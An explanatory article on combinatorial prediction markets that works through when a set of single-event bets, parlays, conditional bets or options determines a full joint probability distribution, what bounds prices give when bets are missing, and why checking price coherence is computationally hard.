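# Combinatorial prediction markets: can a set of bets reveal a full joint probability distribution?

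## What is a joint forecast, and why do separate bets leave it open?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payment depends on how an uncertain event turns out. Traders have used these markets to bet on elections, sports, economic statistics and box-office revenue. A combinatorial prediction market also takes bets on how several events turn out together, such as one party winning both chambers of a legislature, or a war breaking out and the oil price doubling. A forecast of such combined outcomes is called a joint forecast, and it contains more information than separate forecasts for each event. Markets that take bets on each event separately do not produce a joint forecast, however much people trade in them.

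### From prices to probabilities

"Security" is a general term for these contracts, which go by many names. The simplest kind, a single-event security, pays $1 if one named event happens and nothing otherwise. *Prediction Markets*, an early survey by Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), calls it a winner-takes-all contract.

Suppose such a security on an event A costs $0.60. A risk-neutral trader cares only about the average gain, not the risk. If this trader thinks A has a 70% chance, the security is worth $0.70 to them on average, so they expect to gain ten cents on each purchase. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain ten cents by selling. A risk-neutral trader buys at any price below their own probability and sells at any price above it. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until the two balance. For this reason, people often read the price as the traders' collective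 belief, as Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012) point out in *Designing Informative Securities*.

That balance is not necessarily the traders' average belief. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered risk-neutral traders who disagree with each other and stake everything they have. Suppose each has $60 and the price is $0.60. A buyer can afford 100 securities, while a seller risks only $0.40 on each and can sell 150. Purchases match sales only if there are three buyers for every two sellers, which means that 60% of the traders put the chance above 0.60 and 40% put it below. The price determines only that split, so the average belief could be as low as 0.36 (the buyers all barely above 0.60, the sellers all at zero) or as high as 0.84.

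That problem depends on the assumption that traders bet their whole wealth on the slightest edge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, assumed instead that traders dislike risk. If a trader's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, then a trader with wealth y and belief q buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) securities at a price of π. This quantity is linear in belief, so purchases and sales cancel exactly when π equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if richer traders hold different views. For other common degrees of risk aversion, and beliefs spread over ten percentage points, they found that price and average belief usually differ by less than one percentage point. The gap widens when traders disagree more, and when prices are near $0 or $1. Hedging can also widen it, because someone whose business suffers if A happens may pay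 more for the security than their belief warrants. The price is then a risk-neutral probability, which blends belief and attitude to risk.

The prices have been fairly good forecasts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's survey covers four US presidential elections on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. In the last week before the vote, the prices missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, against 2.1 for the final Gallup poll. A single miss proves little, because one in twenty candidates with a true 95% chance should lose. In August 2026, for example, traders put Francesca Hong's chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor at roughly 95%, and she lost (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*).

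### Two events, four states

Suppose a security on event A, "the party wins the Senate", trades at $0.60, and a security on event B, "the party wins the House", trades at $0.50. If prices are probabilities, P(A) is 0.60 and P(B) is 0.50. How likely is the party to win both?

To answer, one has to list the ways the two events can turn out together. Each complete combination is a state, and here there are four: the party wins both chambers, the Senate only, the House only, or neither. An event is then a set of states. A consists of "both" and "Senate only". A joint distribution assigns a probability to every state, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and the probability of a single event is the sum over its states. Two very different joint distributions fit the same two prices:

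| State | A security pays | B security pays | Independent distribution | Linked distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers | $1 | $1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Senate only | $1 | $0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| House only | $0 | $1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In each distribution, the first two rows add up to 0.60, the chance of winning the Senate, and the "both" and "House only" rows add up to 0.50, the chance of winning the House. But one distribution gives a 0.30 chance of winning both chambers and a 0.80 chance of winning at least one, while the other gives 0.50 and 0.60.

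The two distributions differ in how A and B depend on each other, which conditional probability measures. The probability of A given B is the chance of A among only those states in which B happens, or P(A and B) divided by P(B). In the independent distribution, that is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, the same as P(A). Two events are independent when learning whether one happened doesn't change the chance of the other, or equivalently, when P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B). In the linked distribution, P(A given B) is 0.50/0.50 = 1.00, which means the party never takes the House without the Senate.

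Suppose the House result comes in first on election night. In the independent case, the Senate security should stay at $0.60 either way. In the linked case, it should jump to $1.00 if the party has won the House and drop to $0.20 if it has lost. Before the vote, nobody could have told from the two prices which case to expect.

More trading by risk-neutral traders would not have settled which distribution was right. A trader who is certain of the linked distribution and sees prices of $0.60 and $0.50 agrees with both, so neither security offers an expected profit. Buying one of each doesn't help, because the pair costs $1.10 and pays $1.10 on average under either distribution. The payoff varies more under the linked distribution, where the pair pays $2 half the time and nothing 40% of the time, but that doesn't matter to a risk-neutral trader. The trader has valuable information about the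 election but no profitable way to bet on it, and adding more such traders wouldn't change that.

Exchanges have begun to list the missing bets on combinations of outcomes. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Kalshi, an American exchange regulated as a futures market, had separate markets on control of each chamber and another on the four combinations. In an article written when the Senate was close to a toss-up, Kalshi gave the Democrats a 51% chance of winning the Senate and an 84% chance of winning the House. If the two results were independent, the chance of a Democratic sweep would be about 43%. The combination market put it at 50%, with 37% for a Democratic House and Republican Senate, 14% for a Republican sweep and 1% for a Democratic Senate and Republican House. (These add up to 102%, presumably because of rounding and the gap between buying and selling prices.) Dividing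 50 by 51 gives an implied chance of about 98% that the Democrats win the House if they win the Senate. The prices were much closer to the linked distribution than to the independent one, which makes sense if a national swing moves both chambers.

Dependence has less effect on the joint probability when one of the events is nearly certain. Four days before the vote, Polymarket's *Balance of Power*, the equivalent market on a rival exchange, had a Democratic sweep at 71%, a Democratic House with a Republican Senate at 23%, a Republican sweep at 6% and a Republican House with a Democratic Senate at under 1%. These prices imply that the Democrats had about a 94% chance of winning the House and 72% of winning the Senate. If the two results were independent, the chance of a Democratic sweep would be about 67%, only four points below the quoted price. The Democrats took both chambers, according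 to Xinhua's *Democrats projected to win control of U.S. Congress in midterm elections* (2026), but a single result is very little evidence of whether 71% or 67% was the better forecast.

### Betting on the connection

A parlay, which exchanges also call a combo, is one of two kinds of security that let people bet on dependence. It pays $1 only if several named events all happen. In the running example, a parlay on A and B is worth $0.30 under the independent distribution and $0.50 under the linked one. If it trades at $0.30, a trader who believes the linked distribution can now act on that belief by buying the parlay, for an expected gain of $0.20. The parlay's price also lets us fill in the rest of the table by subtraction. "Senate only" is P(A) minus the parlay's price, "House only" is P(B) minus the parlay's price, and "neither" is the remaining probability. With more events, a single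 parlay is not enough to determine the full distribution. The completeness condition specifies exactly which sets of bets are enough.

A conditional security is a bet on A given B. The buyer pays a price and receives $1 if both events happen, or nothing if B happens without A. If B doesn't happen, the exchange cancels the bet and refunds the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's survey gives an example from 2002, before the invasion of Iraq. An exchange could have listed two securities that each paid the future price of oil, one valid only if Saddam Hussein lost power within a year and the other only if he kept it, with refunds otherwise. The gap between the two prices would have shown how much higher or lower traders expected the oil price to be if he lost power. Few such markets existed at the time of the survey, and a price gap like this does not necessarily measure cause and effect.

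A parlay can be turned into a conditional bet. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) describes a trade in which someone gives up q units of the security on B in exchange for one parlay on A and B. Suppose q = 0.60. If B doesn't happen, both securities are worthless and nobody gains or loses. If both events happen, the trader collects $1 and has given up $0.60, a gain of $0.40. If B happens without A, the trader loses $0.60. A conditional security bought at $0.60 has the same gains and losses. So a market with a parlay on A and B and a security on B already lets traders make the conditional bet, and someone who believes P(A given B) is above 0.60 should want to make it.

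The theory is older than the exchanges. In *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, Arrow (1964) imagined one security for each state, paying one unit of money if that state occurs and nothing otherwise, and observed that any other security is a bundle of these. The security on A, for instance, is the bundle of "both" and "Senate only". Arrow was studying how an economy shares out risk. In the early 2000s, Hanson proposed letting people bet on every combination of a set of variables in order to forecast them jointly.

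Arrow's contracts, or state securities, would supply the missing bets if there were not so many states. Two yes/no events have four states, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. Chen and colleagues cite the American college basketball tournament, which has 9.2 quintillion possible outcomes. An exchange cannot list a security for each outcome, so it has to offer fewer bets or find a way to quote prices for combinations only when a customer asks.

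### Expressing, recovering, containing

Whether a market yields a joint forecast depends on three things. First, traders must be able to express a joint belief, which the trader with the linked distribution could not do with single-event securities alone. Second, an observer must be able to recover the joint distribution from the prices, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose the market keeps the parlay on A and B and adds a security on a third event C, "the party wins the governorship of Ohio". Traders can now express what they believe about the two chambers together, but the prices don't show how the governorship is related to either chamber. They fix the chance of each of the four chamber combinations and the overall chance of winning Ohio, but not how the chance of winning Ohio is divided among the four combinations.

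Two traders could accept every listed price even if one thinks the party never wins Ohio without also winning the Senate and the other thinks the two races are independent.

Prices may also fail to reflect what the traders know. Suppose an operator opens a market in the four state securities of the Senate and House example at $0.25 each, and nobody trades. Traders could have expressed any joint belief, and an observer can read a full joint distribution from the prices, but that distribution is worthless because no one's knowledge has gone into it. Hanson describes a less artificial case, in which only one trader has information about an event and the others know they lack it. Nobody sensible will bet against that trader, so in an ordinary market there are no trades and the information never reaches the prices.

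Chen and colleagues state two of these requirements formally. The price of each security should converge to its expected value given all the traders' pooled information, and the final prices should correspond to a single estimate of the probability of each event of interest. A market can meet either requirement without meeting the other. They give the example of a security that pays $1 whatever happens, which is always priced correctly but gives no information about the future.

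## Which sets of bets determine every probability?

Prices of $0.60 for the Senate security and $0.50 for the House security fit many joint distributions. Adding the price of a parlay on both chambers leaves only one. We can see why by listing what each security pays in each state, assuming the parlay trades at $0.45.

| State | Sure payment | A (Senate) | B (House) | Parlay on A and B | Implied probability |
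|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | 0.45 |
| Senate only | $1 | $1 | $0 | $0 | 0.15 |
| House only | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0 | 0.05 |
| Neither | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0.35 |
| Price | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.50 | $0.45 | |

If prices are expected payments, each column gives one equation, in which the price equals the sum of each payment times the probability of its state. The parlay pays only in "both", so that state has probability 0.45. The A security pays in "both" and "Senate only", which have a combined probability of 0.60, so "Senate only" has 0.15. In the same way, "House only" has 0.05. The sure payment makes all four probabilities add up to 1, which leaves 0.35 for "neither". Without the parlay, there would be only three equations for four unknowns.

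Not every additional security would have helped. Suppose the exchange had replaced the parlay with a security that pays $1 if the party loses the Senate. Its column is the sure payment minus the A column, so its price should be $0.40, which anyone could have worked out from the price of A. A column is independent of the others if adding and subtracting multiples of them cannot reproduce it. The rank of the table is the largest number of independent columns in it. The rank is 4 with the parlay but only 3 with the "loses the Senate" security.

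### The rank condition

Proposition 1 of Chen and colleagues gives the general result, and they describe the idea behind it as well known. It uses a table of each bet's payment in each state, with an added column of ones for the sure payment. The prices determine the joint distribution for every possible set of trader beliefs if and only if the rank of this table equals the number of states.

One half of the proof shows that if the rank equals the number of states, two different distributions cannot give the same prices. In that case there are as many independent equations as unknown probabilities, and such a system has at most one solution.

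For the other half, suppose the rank is smaller. Then some shift of probability between states changes neither the total nor any price. With only the A and B securities, one can add the same amount to "both" and "neither" and take it from "Senate only" and "House only". A shift of 0.20 turns the independent distribution, in which a sweep had probability 0.30, into the linked one, in which it had 0.50. Such a shift could push some state below zero, so Chen and colleagues mix in a large share of the uniform distribution, which gives every state the same positive probability. A small shift then produces a second valid distribution with identical prices.

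The words "whatever the traders believe" matter because an incomplete market can still determine every probability at some prices. If A trades at $1.00 and B at $0.50, then "both" and "Senate only" must each have probability 0.50, even without a parlay price. Any other assignment that matched these prices would make a probability negative.

When the four columns are independent, traders can also combine them to produce any column of four payments, and the market is called complete. Someone who wants $1 only in "House only" buys B and sells the parlay, at a cost of $0.05. Someone who wants $1 only in "neither" sets aside $1, sells A and B, and buys the parlay, for a total cost of 1 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.45 = $0.35. These costs equal the probabilities of the two states in the table. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010) explains that in a complete market a trader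 can hedge any risk and can move the prices to match any joint distribution.

That paper defines a market as complete if it has one fewer independent security than there are states, since the sure payment serves as the last one. This only works if the securities are also independent of the sure payment. For example, "wins the Senate", "loses the Senate" and "wins the House" are three independent securities on four states, but the first two together pay a sure dollar, so the market is incomplete.

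### How many bets that takes

A set of M yes/no events has 2^M states, so a complete market needs 2^M − 1 independent securities. Two events need 3 securities, and ten need 1,023. Fifty events, roughly the number of state contests in a US presidential election, need about 10^15. At a million securities per second, an exchange would take about 36 years to list them all.

Most of the 1,023 securities needed to determine every probability for ten events are bets on large combinations. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) count the combinations by size in *LOPMM*. There are 10 single events, 45 pairs, 120 triples, 210 groups of four and so on, up to the one parlay on all ten. A market that lists every single event and every pair has 55 of the 1,023 securities.

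Leaving out a single security can make the joint distribution impossible to determine. Suppose three events are each priced at $0.50, and parlays on each pair are priced at $0.25. These prices fit three independent fair coin flips, where all three events happen with probability 0.125. They also fit a distribution in which either none of the events or exactly two happen, with each of those four outcomes equally likely, so the probability of all three is zero. Distinguishing the two distributions requires the price of the seventh security, the three-event parlay.

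Actual trading falls far short of these numbers. Moshrefi and colleagues counted 5.76 million different parlays traded on Kalshi in one week of September 2026, built from 191,806 underlying markets. That many carefully chosen securities could complete a market on 22 events.

The count of 2^M − 1 assumes that every combination is possible, but logical links between events can reduce it greatly. The hundred events "the party gets at least 1% of the vote", "at least 2%" and so on up to 100% have only 101 possible combinations, because a party that gets at least 40% also gets at least 39%.

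### Different bets, same information

Many sets of securities satisfy the rank condition. The simplest is the set of state securities, whose prices are the probabilities, but these are awkward to trade. With ten events, the average state security costs less than a tenth of a cent, and people are bad at judging very small probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that in a presidential election, traders would have to bid on combinations that specify the outcome in Ohio, Florida, Illinois and every other state.

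Single-event securities and parlays are more natural bets, and there are exactly enough of them to determine every probability. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists one contract for every non-empty group of events, which pays $1 if all the events in the group happen. M events have 2^M − 1 such groups. These contracts are independent, because their prices determine the probability of every state. The parlay on all M events pays in one state, so its price is that state's probability. A parlay that leaves out one event pays in that state and one other, so subtracting the first price gives the other state's probability. Continuing down to the single events gives the probability of every state in which something happens, and the remaining probability belongs to the state in which nothing does.

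Suppose the market adds event C, the Ohio governorship, at $0.40. Parlays on A and C, B and C, and all three trade at $0.35, $0.30 and $0.28. The chance that the party wins the Senate and nothing else is

P(A) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) + P(A and B and C) = 0.60 − 0.45 − 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.08.

The last term adds back the probability that the party wins everything, because the two subtractions remove it twice. This procedure, called inclusion-exclusion, gives all eight probabilities from the seven prices.

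This method works less well when prices are imprecise. In a sample of Kalshi markets with similar amounts of money at stake, Rana and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 5.12 cents for single events and 11.89 cents for combos. In the Senate and House example, the 5% chance of "House only" is the difference between two prices, so with gaps of that size the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 13%. For ten events, the chance that none happens is a sum of 1,024 terms, and their errors can add up.

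### A chain of conditional bets

Conditional securities can also do the job. Let the market list B at $0.50, A given B, and A given not B. The distribution with a parlay price of $0.45 implies a price of 0.45/0.50 = $0.90 for A given B, and 0.15/0.50 = $0.30 for A given not B. Including the refunds, the payments are:

| State | B | A given B | A given not B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers | $1 | $1 | $0.30 (refund) |
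| Senate only | $0 | $0.90 (refund) | $1 |
| House only | $1 | $0 | $0.30 (refund) |
| Neither | $0 | $0.90 (refund) | $0 |
| Price | $0.50 | $0.90 | $0.30 |

With a column of ones added, the rank is 4. Multiplying gives the state probabilities: 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 for "both", 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 for "House only", 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 for "Senate only" and 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 for "neither".

*Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (Pennock and Wellman, 2000) extends the chain to any number of events. The market needs one security on the first event, two on the second (one for each outcome of the first), four on the third, and so on. The total for M events, 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(M−1), is again 2^M − 1. Chain prices can never contradict one another, because any prices between $0 and $1 multiply out to some joint distribution. This is an advantage over parlays, since no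 distribution matches a parlay priced above one of its own events.

A conditional price is uninformative when traders consider its condition impossible. If B trades at $0, the state probabilities still follow, since "both" and "House only" must be zero and the price of A given not B determines how the rest is divided. But every buyer of A given B expects a refund, so $0.10 and $0.90 are equally acceptable prices, and neither shows how likely the party would be to win the Senate if it did win the House. Parlays don't provide this probability either, because dividing the parlay's price by the price of B means dividing zero by zero.

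The problem begins before the price reaches zero. If B has a 1% chance and A given B is 30 cents too cheap, a buyer expects to gain only 0.3 cents per security and has to tie up the purchase price until the House result is known, so few traders would bother to correct the mistake.

### Arrow's reason for wanting completeness

In the paper he presented in Paris in 1952, Arrow studied whether markets could share out risk so well that no other arrangement would make everyone better off, not how to measure beliefs. People could do this by trading every good separately for every state, such as umbrellas if it rains and umbrellas if it stays dry. With S states and C goods, this takes S × C markets. Arrow showed that S + C are enough. People first buy securities that pay money in the states where they will want it, then spend the money in C ordinary markets once they know the state. With 100 states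 and 1,000 goods, this takes 1,100 markets instead of 100,000.

Arrow's result holds even if traders disagree about the probabilities. Prices reflect both what traders believe and how much they value an extra dollar in each state. In Pennock and Wellman's formula, a trader's risk-neutral probability for a state is proportional to the trader's belief multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in that state. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 10% chance of a flood, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them after one. The flood gets a weight of 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and the dry state gets 0.90, so a security that pays $1 if there is a flood costs 0.20/1.10, or about $0.18. This market is complete, so its prices determine exactly one distribution, but they put the chance of a flood at about 18%, not the 10% that everyone believes.

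Pennock and Wellman show that in a complete market, when prices make purchases match sales, all traders agree on the risk-neutral probability of each state, though not necessarily on their actual beliefs. If two traders' risk-neutral probabilities for a state differed, both could gain from another trade.

Risk sharing can also succeed in a market that is far from complete. Pennock and Wellman give the extreme case of identical traders in a market with no securities. These traders could not gain by trading risk with one another, so they lose nothing by not trading, but the market gives an observer no forecast.

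### Options and numerical outcomes

A call option pays the amount by which an asset's value exceeds a fixed level, called the strike, and pays nothing if the value is lower. Ross (1976), in *Options and Efficiency*, argued that options on existing assets can cover outcomes that the assets alone do not, and that all of these options can be written on one portfolio. The online lesson *Completing Markets* illustrates this with an asset that pays $1, $2 or $3 in three states. An option with a strike of $1.50 pays $0, $0.50 or $1.50, and one with a strike of $2.50 pays $0, $0 or $0.50. The payoffs of the asset and the two options are linearly independent, so the market is complete.

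A parlay is a call option with a strike of $1 on a pair of securities, one Senate and one House. The pair pays $2 in "both", $1 in "Senate only" or "House only", and $0 in "neither", so the option pays $1 in "both" and nothing otherwise. No option on the pair can separate "Senate only" from "House only", because the pair pays $1 in each. *Completing Markets* gives the general rule that options on an asset can complete the market only if the asset pays a different amount in every state. A bundle of one Senate security and two House securities meets this condition, since it pays $3 in "both", $1 in "Senate only", $2 in "House only" and $0 in "neither". Options on the bundle with strikes of $1 and $2 complete the market.

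Such bundles are easy to find. According to Galvani's *Options and market completeness*, Arditti and John showed in the early 1980s that arbitrarily close to any pattern of payments there is one that pays a different amount in every state. For M events, one such bundle holds 1 unit of the first single-event security, 2 of the second, 4 of the third, and so on. Options do not reduce the number of securities needed, because the bundle and the 2^M − 2 options on it again total 2^M − 1.

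Options are more useful when the outcome is a single number. Suppose the event is the party's share of the vote, rounded to a whole percentage point, and a call option pays $1 for each point above its strike. The options with strikes of 50, 51 and 52 trade at $2.10, $1.62 and $1.26. A trader buys one at 50, sells two at 51 and buys one at 52. If the share is 50 or lower, none of the options pays. If it is 51, the combination pays $1. If it is 52, the $2 gained on the first option cancels the $2 lost on the two sold, and at higher shares the payoffs of all four options cancel. The combination, which traders call a butterfly, is therefore the state security for 51%. It costs 2.10 − 2 × 1.62 + 1.26 = $0.12, so the implied chance of exactly 51% is 12%.

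Breeden and Litzenberger worked out this method in 1978, inspired by Ross, as Breeden (2024) recounts in *Stock Market Insurance Prices, BL Skew, Conditional Marginal Utilities*. If C(k) is the price of the option with strike k, the probability of the outcome k is C(k − 1) − 2C(k) + C(k + 1). As the steps between strikes shrink, this becomes the second derivative of C, or how sharply the price curve bends at k. The formula assumes that a sure dollar costs $1. When payment is far off, the result has to be divided by today's price of a sure dollar paid on that date.

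An exact vote share has infinitely many possible values, but an exchange can list only finitely many securities, as *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) notes. In practice, the rank condition therefore applies to ranges. Pricing n ranges takes n − 1 independent securities, and the prices don't determine how probability is spread within each range. Breeden divides a year's return on the S&P 500 share index into seven ranges. He makes no estimates beyond the highest and lowest strikes for which he has data, because his co-author Litzenberger had seen such guesses go badly wrong while working at Goldman Sachs. In Breeden's figures, the price of a $1 payment after a large market fall reached 63 cents in March 2020, as the pandemic hit. He attributes this price partly to fear, so these probabilities can differ widely from a plain forecast.

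Prediction markets can offer the ranges directly. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, 2021) describes a market in which traders choose the endpoints and bet $1 on the outcome landing between them, so the ranges can be as narrow as they like. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, recommends Kalshi's markets on economic statistics to policymakers partly because the markets give a whole distribution instead of a single best guess.

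The bets described so far reveal the distribution of one variable at a time. Suppose one market divides the inflation rate into 20 ranges and another does the same for the unemployment rate. Each market needs 19 securities, for a total of 38. Determining the joint distribution over the 400 pairs of ranges takes 399.

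## What do prices say when some bets are missing?

Exchanges list far fewer bets than a complete market needs, so many joint distributions usually fit their prices. For an event with no bet of its own, the prices alone give only a range, from the lowest probability that any of these distributions assigns to the event to the highest.

Suppose the Senate security trades at $0.60 and the House security at $0.50, with no parlay. Let x be the probability that the party wins both chambers. Then "Senate only" has probability 0.60 − x, "House only" has 0.50 − x, and "neither" has x − 0.10. None of these can be negative, so x lies between 0.10 and 0.50. The linked distribution has x = 0.50. If x = 0.10, the party always wins at least one chamber.

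Arbitrage keeps the parlay's price within both limits. If the parlay trades at $0.55, a trader can sell it and buy the House security for $0.50. The House security pays $1 whenever the parlay does, so the trader keeps at least five cents. If the parlay trades at $0.05, the trader can buy it and sell both single-event securities, which brings in $1.05 after paying for the parlay. The trader then owes at most $1 on balance, so again keeps at least five cents.

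A parlay on two events is worth at most the price of the cheaper event, and at least the sum of the two prices minus $1 (or zero, if that is negative). *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) traces the matching limits for "at least one event happens" to George Boole's *Laws of Thought* (1854), and credits Maurice Fréchet with proving that they are the tightest possible. The limits widen quickly as events are added. If ten events each trade at $0.95, a parlay on all ten could be worth anything from $0.50 to $0.95. If the events were independent, it would be worth about $0.60.

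### The linear program

With more events, or with some parlays already listed, the limits come from a linear program, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states, which cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and must reproduce every listed price. Minimising the total probability of the states in which the unlisted event happens gives the lower limit, and maximising it gives the upper limit. Theodore Hailperin set the problem out this way in 1965.

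Boole posed an older form of this problem when he sought, given the probabilities of some events, "to find the probability of some other event connected with them". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti answered him with what he called the fundamental theorem of probability. *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) proves that the possible probabilities of the new event form a single interval that includes its endpoints, unless no distribution fits the given probabilities. The interval has no gaps because a mixture of two distributions that fit the prices also fits them. For example, an equal mixture of the two extreme distributions for the Senate and House puts the chance of a sweep at 0.30.

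Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, turned the theorem into a linear program that a computer can solve, and extended it to numerical quantities as well as events. ("Prevision" is de Finetti's word for an expected value.) For example, the expected number of chambers the party wins is exactly 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, even though the market is incomplete, because a Senate security and a House security together pay $1 for each chamber won. Their version also accepts ranges as inputs, which suits real markets, where buying and selling prices differ. If traders can sell the Senate security at $0.58 and buy it at $0.62, and sell the House security at $0.48 and buy it at $0.52, the chance of a sweep lies between 0.06 and 0.52.

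How much the prices reveal depends on the question. *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017) uses the same program to find limits on the chance that two events both happen or both fail to happen. In the election example, the chance of winning both chambers or neither is x + (x − 0.10), which could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90.

Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, which here is about trades. The highest possible probability of an event equals the cost of the cheapest bundle of cash and listed securities that pays at least $1 whenever the event happens and never leaves its holder owing money. For a sweep, that bundle is one House security, at $0.50. The lowest possible probability equals the cost of the most expensive bundle that never pays more than the parlay would. That bundle is one security of each kind and a debt of $1, at a total cost of $0.10.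 A dealer who quotes the parlay between $0.10 and $0.50 is safe from arbitrage but can still lose money to better-informed customers.

### Three events and the missing parlay

Take the three events from the previous section, each at $0.50, with every pair parlay at $0.25. Let t be the unknown probability that all three happen. Inclusion-exclusion gives the rest:

| Number of events that happen | Number of states | Probability of each state | If t = 0 | If t = 0.125 | If t = 0.25 |
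|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | t | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Two | 3 | 0.25 − t | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| One | 3 | t | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| None | 1 | 0.25 − t | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

No probability is negative as long as t is between 0 and 0.25. Setting t = 0.125 gives the three fair coins from the previous section, and t = 0 gives that section's other distribution, in which the number of events that happen is always even. At t = 0.25, the number is always odd. All three distributions give the same six prices.

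Raising t takes the same amount of probability from each of the four even states and adds that amount to each of the four odd ones. A pair parlay pays in one even state and one odd state, and a single-event security pays in two of each, so their prices don't change.

The value of t can make a large difference to a forecast of C once the results of A and B are known. If the events are three fair coin flips, C still has a 50% chance, but if the number of events that happen is always even, A and B determine C. Such a link can arise naturally. Let A be "the party wins the Senate", B be "the party wins the House" and C be "different parties control the two chambers". If A and B are independent and each has a 50% chance, every price matches the table, and the three events can never all happen together.

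With more events, listing every pair can leave the joint distribution even less determined. Suppose ten events trade at $0.50 each and all 45 pair parlays trade at $0.25. If the events are independent, all ten happen with probability 1/1,024, so a parlay on all ten is worth about a tenth of a cent. The same 55 prices also fit a distribution in which all ten happen with probability 1/12, exactly five with probability 1/2, and exactly four with probability 5/12, where the five or four are chosen at random. The parlay is then worth 8.3 cents, about 85 times as much.

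Strong links between events can narrow the range. In the earlier example with the Senate, the House and the Ohio governorship, the chance of winning all three must still be between 0.25 and 0.30 when the price of the three-event parlay is missing. A lower value would make the probability of winning only the House negative, and a higher one would exceed the price of the House and governorship parlay.

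### Prices that no distribution fits

Sometimes the linear program has no solution because the prices are incoherent, meaning that no joint distribution matches them. Rana and colleagues list Kalshi combos quoted above the price of one of the events in the combo, which anyone can spot by comparing two numbers. Other cases are harder to see.

Suppose three events trade at $0.50 each and every parlay on two of them trades at $0. The prices for any one pair are consistent, since two events with a 50% chance each can be mutually exclusive. But if no two of the three can happen together, at most one happens, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. These prices add up to $1.50, so no joint distribution fits all of them.

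A trader can profit by selling the three single-event securities for $1.50 and buying the three pair parlays for nothing:

| Events that happen | Trader owes on singles | Trader collects on pairs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $1.50 |
| One | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Two | $2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Three | $3 | $3 | $1.50 |

The trader has already collected $1.50 and will owe at most $1, which guarantees a profit of at least $0.50. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti proved in 1931 that no Dutch book can be made against a bookmaker exactly when the bookmaker's odds agree with some probability distribution.

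*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) discusses the same impossibility as a story about three closed boxes. Whichever two are opened, one is full and the other is empty. This is possible only if nobody can open all three. A prediction market eventually settles all three events, so at least two must have the same outcome, and anyone who bet that those two would differ has to pay.

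Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, give the complete conditions for three events and their pairs. There are sixteen inequalities. Twelve involve one pair at a time, and are Boole's and Fréchet's limits again. The other four involve all three events. One of them requires that the three single prices minus the three pair prices come to no more than $1, which is the condition the example breaks. The remaining three have the form

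P(A and B) + P(A and C) − P(B and C) ≤ P(A).

This fails if, for example, A always happens together with B and always together with C, but B and C never happen together.

These extra conditions rule out many combinations of pair probabilities that satisfy the pairwise limits. Jha and Nechita fixed each of three events at 0.50 and drew the three pair probabilities at random from the range that the pairwise limits allow. Only a third of the draws fitted any joint distribution. When the events all had the same probability of a third or less, half of the draws did.

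Checking each pair of bets separately guarantees coherent prices only if the listed pairs form no loop. With parlays on A and B and on B and C, but none on A and C, any prices within the pairwise limits are coherent, because some distribution that links A and C only through B will match them. Adding a parlay on A and C closes the loop, and the prices can then conflict even if each pair is within its limits.

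### Why checking coherence is hard

The linear program can in principle settle any case, but it has one unknown for every state. Twenty events need about a million unknowns, which a computer can handle, but fifty need about 10^15. Kaski and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard even when the market lists only single events and pairs. This means that no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

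Map colouring shows where the difficulty comes from. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match is a standard NP-hard problem, and it can be written as a set of prices. Each country has three events, "red", "green" and "blue", priced at a third of a dollar each. A parlay on two colours for the same country has a price of zero, and so does every parlay on two neighbours having the same colour.

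The prices are coherent exactly when the map can be coloured with three colours. If they are coherent, every state with positive probability is a valid colouring, because it gives each country exactly one colour and gives neighbours different colours. If a valid colouring exists, shuffling its three colours at random gives every country each colour a third of the time, which matches all the prices. A map of 50 countries needs fewer than 750 prices. A fast general test for coherence would quickly show whether any map can be coloured this way.

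Caprara, Furini and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness of some optimization problems over correlation polyhedra*, credit the original proof to Itamar Pitowsky, who used a puzzle about logical statements. They also point out that if any distribution matches the prices, then one with few possible states does too. For 50 events with every single and pair listed, there are 1,275 prices, and if these are coherent, some distribution that gives positive probability to at most 1,276 states will fit them. Anyone who has such a distribution can quickly prove that the prices are coherent, but finding the right states among about 10^15 is hard.

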